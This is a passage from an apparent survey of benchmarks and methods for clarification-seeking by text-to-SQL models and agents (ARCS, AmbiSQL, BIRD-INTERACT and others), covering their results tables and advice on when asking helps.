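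Two readings of a question can give the same answer today and different answers after someone corrects a record. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) describes a user who asks for total revenue. Three completed orders add up to $100, and a pending order has no amount. The total is $100 whether or not pending orders count, because the database skips the empty cell. If the missing amount turns out to be $50, the total is $150 with the pending order and $100 without it.

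The request and the data are both unclear here, so the agent should ask about the request first. If the user says that only completed orders count, the agent doesn't need to look up the missing amount.

To see how common such hidden disagreements are, Liang and colleagues took pairs of queries for ambiguous questions and swapped two values in the database. In 424 of 1,206 cases (35%), the queries agreed before the swap and disagreed after it. The swaps were artificial, so this isn't the rate at which real corrections would make queries disagree. Yin and colleagues are right to skip the question for a one-off answer, but an agent that saves the query for a monthly report should ask.

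Liang and colleagues also simulated 120 sales tasks, each with one open choice about the request and three about duplicate records. They ran every task with each of the 16 combinations as the truth, for a total of 1,920 runs:

- An agent that answered at once, without asking, was wrong in 580 runs (30%).
- An agent that asked all four questions was always right, but 79% of its questions made no difference to the answer.
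- Agents that asked only when two query results showed that a choice mattered were always right with an average of about 0.8 questions.

These agents had an advantage, because the simulated user always told the truth and the right combination was always on the list.

### ARCS

*ARCS*, by Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), is the benchmark closest to normal use. It uses six existing databases unchanged, covering subjects such as banking, retail and basketball, whereas earlier benchmarks often created ambiguity by adding duplicate columns or writing questions to a template. GPT-4.1 drafted 180 questions for each database. The researchers selected the realistic and ambiguous ones, revised them, and wrote a query for every valid combination of interpretations. The final 101 questions took about 2.5 hours each.

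Finding every ambiguity was hard even for the researchers. In a second round of checks, they found mistakes, such as missed ambiguities, in over 60% of their annotations. In a final round, they found mistakes in fewer than 2%.

They give each ambiguity a linguistic type and a database type. The linguistic type is semantic if a word or phrase has several meanings, and syntactic if the sentence has several structures. The database type depends on whether the readings differ in the column, the table, the value or the computation. Together these make eight types. "New York" could be a city or a state, but it isn't ambiguous if the database has only a city column. A precise phrase becomes ambiguous if several columns fit it.

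One question is "Report the total revenue for each nation in 1995." It has four ambiguities:

- Revenue can be before or after discounts.
- It can include or exclude returned items.
- The nation can be the customer's or the supplier's.
- The year can refer to any of four dates, including the order date and the date the customer received the goods.

This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 possible queries.

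For each task, the researchers chose an intended reading of every ambiguity and gave these readings to a language model that plays the user. When the tested system asks a question, the simulated user first identifies which ambiguity the question is about, then answers using only the information about that ambiguity. Without this separation, simulated users tended to reveal answers to questions the system hadn't asked.

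Most of the paper gives the number of tasks as 311, but the section on the simulated user gives 331. The results fit only 311. For example, GPT-5's score of 57.88% is 180 of 311 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 331 gives that percentage.

The researchers tested 23 models. Each model listed the ambiguities, the simulated user chose among the readings, and the model wrote the query. In a separate test, the model received the intended readings and only had to write the query. These are some of the results, at each model's default level of reasoning:

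| Model | Found every ambiguity | Listed exactly the right ones | Correct result after asking | Correct result when told the readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.2% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.8% | 9.3% | 51.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31.2% | 10.6% | 46.3% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.4% | 13.8% | 44.1% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.5% | 8.0% | 38.6% | 67.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.7% | 1.6% | 26.1% | 52.1% |

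Finding ambiguities seems to be a separate skill from writing SQL, since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did about equally well when they knew the intended readings but were 19 points apart when they had to ask. GPT-6 Sol wrote better queries than GPT-5 but did worse overall because it missed more ambiguities. The test didn't include the best models of late 2026.

In each of 184 tasks, GPT-5 found every ambiguity but also listed at least one false ambiguity or added a false reading to a real one. This barely lowers the accuracy score, because the simulated user can reject a pointless question and the model can still write the right query. A real user would have to read all of those questions.

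The prompt probably contributed to GPT-5's long lists, because it described the question as ambiguous and included a request for a comprehensive list. ARCS therefore doesn't show whether a model would notice an ambiguity without being told, or how often it would ask for clarification when a request is clear.

Some of the correct answers were also lucky. Claude Opus 4.5 got 38.6% of tasks right but found every ambiguity in only 22.5%. A model that misses an ambiguity can still happen to pick the intended reading. The scoring also accepts extra columns, so a model can sometimes cover two readings, for example by returning both gross and net revenue.

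### Multiple choice or free dialogue

Hu and colleagues used o4-mini to compare several ways of asking the user for clarification. They estimated the user's effort as the number of tokens the user writes plus a tenth of the number the user reads.

| Way of asking | Correct results | User effort |
|---|---|---|
| Free dialogue, no limit | 43.7% | 34 |
| Free dialogue, up to three questions | 39.6% | 27 |
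| Free dialogue, one question | 31.5% | 20 |
| One list of complete readings | 28.9% | 39 |
| Multiple choice for each ambiguity | 42.4% | 18 |

Multiple choice was almost as accurate as unlimited dialogue, with a difference of four tasks, and took about half the effort. Part of that reduction comes from the effort formula, which counts writing a token as ten times the effort of reading one. The list of complete interpretations did worst, probably because it grows so quickly. The revenue question would need a list of 32 entries, but four multiple-choice questions cover the same interpretations.

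Eight people also tried both methods on a retail database. They rated the effort at 2.6 out of 7 for multiple choice and 3.5 for dialogue, but their confidence in the results was nearly the same (5.4 and 5.3). With so few people and three questions per method, these ratings are only a rough indication.

If a multiple-choice question leaves out the right reading, a hurried user may choose the nearest one, and tests with a simulated user that has a fixed list of readings won't reveal this problem. *AMBISQL*, a system by Ding, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba, therefore adds two options to every question. "Others" lets users type their own answer, and "Abstain" lets them skip an irrelevant question.

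AmbiSQL sorts ambiguities into seven types. Three come from the database:

- It is unclear which column or table the user means.
- The user's word differs from the stored value, as when someone asks about "New York City" and the database has "NYC".
- It is unclear whether to filter, sort or group.

The other four concern facts and reasoning outside the database:

- The system could take a fact from the database or from the model's own knowledge.
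- The request lacks context, such as the currencies for an exchange rate.
- The request assumes something false.
- A time or place could be more or less exact.

When a request mentions drivers born after the end of the Vietnam War, AmbiSQL offers 29 March 1973 and 30 April 1975 as possible dates for the war's end. For "Fresno schools", it would offer the city and the county. Ding and colleagues present AmbiSQL as a demonstration with 40 example questions and report no accuracy figures.

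### BIRD-INTERACT

In *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), Huo, Xu and colleagues deliberately made clear requests unclear. Some changes affect the request, such as replacing an exact age limit with "elderly people". Others affect the documentation. For example, "urgent care" depends on a score called AVS, which depends on two other measures, and the researchers removed the definition of AVS. The databases also have empty cells in important fields. The main set has 600 tasks, averaging 3.9 ambiguities each. Every task has a follow-up request that the model sees only after solving the first.

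GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks when it had to follow a fixed conversation, and 17.00% when it could decide when to ask the user, query the database or read the documentation. GPT-5 had the best result in the free setting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best in the fixed one, with 16.33%. These models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

The scores depend on how hard the queries are as well as on how well models ask for clarification. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses the same benchmark but leaves out the tasks that a model fails even after receiving every clarification. Huo and colleagues have some evidence that asking was a problem for GPT-5. Its results improved significantly when they gave it the clarifications that two other models had obtained.

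In the free setting, submitting a query and asking the user made up 61% of all actions across the seven models, although these actions used the most resources. The models looked through the schema and documentation much less often. Reading a definition doesn't take any of the user's time, so an agent should normally do that before asking.

### Whether agents ask on their own

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested agents on simulated office tasks with missing details. The agents had a tool for asking the user, and each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the task, by which time they may already have acted on a guess.

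*AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents tended to invent missing tool inputs rather than ask for them. *AgentAbstain* pairs tasks in which the agent should ask with similar ones in which it should go ahead. Without the second kind, an agent that always asked would get a perfect score.

*CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask for clarification and reports results on both vague and clear instructions. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how often they decided correctly.

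Models that answer database questions also make choices the question leaves open, without telling the user. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, give the example of finding the average daily rental price of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another $6 for six days, the average of the daily prices is $2.00, but the average price divided by the average duration is $1.50.

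Researchers wrote 204 requests that each had two reasonable readings, and asked four models to state their assumptions and give a query for any other reasonable reading. The models often left out a reading they were able to compute. Among requests where a model could compute both readings when asked for each separately, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both for the ambiguous request 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%.

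The models almost never raised a choice that the wording had already settled (at most once in 204 requests). GPT-5's long lists in ARCS suggest a tendency to raise unnecessary choices, but the two prompts differed, as Xu and colleagues told the models not to invent alternatives. How much an agent asks seems to depend a lot on its instructions, which an organisation can change.

### Showing every reading instead of asking

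If the agent only has to answer a question, it can skip the clarification and show the result for each reading. Xu and colleagues tested this with a method that works in three steps:

1. The model lists the readings of the request, if there is more than one.
2. It writes a separate query for each reading, up to four.
3. The software runs the queries, removes duplicate results and shows one answer with the others as alternatives.

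With a simulated user, this took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking first. More requests also ended with the right result, since no further query, which could go wrong, was needed when the first screen showed the correct answer. The simulated user always recognised the reading it wanted, but a real user comparing $2.00 with $1.50 may not.

When the user chooses a reading, the agent should keep the original request and add the choice to it as one sentence. This gave the right result for 80.7% of readings. Having the model rewrite the whole request lowered the figure by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points, mostly because the rewrite left out another requirement, such as a formula or a column.

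Showing the user every possible interpretation doesn't work for actions. An agent can show a nurse two possible glucose values, but it can't both give and withhold the glucose gel. The approach also becomes unwieldy when there are many interpretations, such as the 32 for the revenue question.

### Unclear requests and unclear data

Most of these tests measure ambiguity in the request. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, creates vague shopping tasks by deleting words such as "black" or "leather" from the instructions. Only the user knows what colour they want, but they may know no more than the agent about what an unclear field in a tool output means.

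A few tests involve facts that are missing from the data. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) simulates an operator who knows things that appear in neither the request nor the records, such as an unwritten standing rule. The agent has to make a plan, and a program calculates exactly how much each missing fact would change the best plan. This shows, without relying on anyone's judgement, whether a question was worth asking.

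The table shows who could resolve the ambiguities in each test outside the laboratory.

| Test | What is unclear | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Which column, table, value or calculation the user's words refer to | Usually the user |
| Xu and colleagues | How to calculate a figure | Usually the user |
| Huo and colleagues | Vague words, removed definitions, empty cells | The user for the words, and often only the database's owners for the rest |
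| Liang and colleagues | What to count, and which duplicate records to trust | The user for the first, and whoever keeps the records for the second |
| *From Questions to Decisions* | Facts missing from the request and the records | The operator |

The simulated users in ARCS and BIRD-INTERACT can clear up every ambiguity that the researchers annotated, including definitions that a real user may not know. Asking real users about data therefore probably helps less than these tests suggest.

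An unreliable answer helps less. If the nurse is right about the laboratory's date format 80% of the time, asking reduces the chance of a wrong date from 50% to 20%, and the information gain is 0.28 bits instead of the 1 bit a fully reliable answer would give. If the nurse is only guessing, the gain is zero, but the agent may treat the date as confirmed.

An agent should ask about the event the data records, not the data's format. A nurse who doesn't know how the laboratory's software writes dates may well remember whether the blood sample was from this week or last month. The options should include "I don't know", and if the nurse chooses it, the agent should ask the laboratory.

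Asking the laboratory takes more effort, but its answer applies to every record from the same system. Suppose 200 records have dates that could be read two ways, and each wrong date carries a penalty of 4 units. If each guess has a 50% chance of being wrong, the expected penalty for guessing is 0.5 × 200 × 4 = 400 units, so asking is clearly worthwhile even if it carries a penalty of 20. Somebody should then check the answer and add it to the tool's description so that no agent has to ask again.

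Asking the user helps least when the evidence is wrong, as with the mislabelled glucose unit or the chloride results coded as creatinine. The agent then sees only one interpretation and calculates that a question would have zero information gain, so it won't ask unless a plausibility check flags the value.

### Too many questions, or nobody to answer them

A user who gets many pointless questions will probably stop reading them and click the first option. In the sales tasks, an agent that asked about everything would ask four questions per task, and about three of them wouldn't matter. Careless answers are worse than no answers in one respect, because the log then shows that a person approved the agent's reading. Simulated users may limit how many questions they accept, but they don't become careless, so these benchmarks can't show how quickly real people do.

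Organisations can settle recurring questions in advance. Hu and colleagues gave every model a short list of conventions, such as returning all tied items when a question asks for the highest value, and told the models not to treat these cases as ambiguous. AmbiSQL stores a user's earlier choices and uses "Abstain" answers to improve later questions.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies cases where one person supervises several agents or tasks, so a question about one task uses attention that another may need more. An agent that searches for the information itself takes longer but leaves the person free. However, an agent with other work to do can ask immediately and carry on while it waits.

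An agent that processes laboratory results at 3 a.m. may have nobody to ask until morning. Under the rule, that delay counts against asking. For a monthly report, the agent can set the unclear records aside, finish the rest and leave a list of questions. It can also use its best guess if it labels the guess and the step is easy to undo. A glucose of 5.4 that may be in mg/dL can't wait until morning, so the agent needs a way to alert whoever is on call. The alert should include the original value and the fact that the unit is missing.
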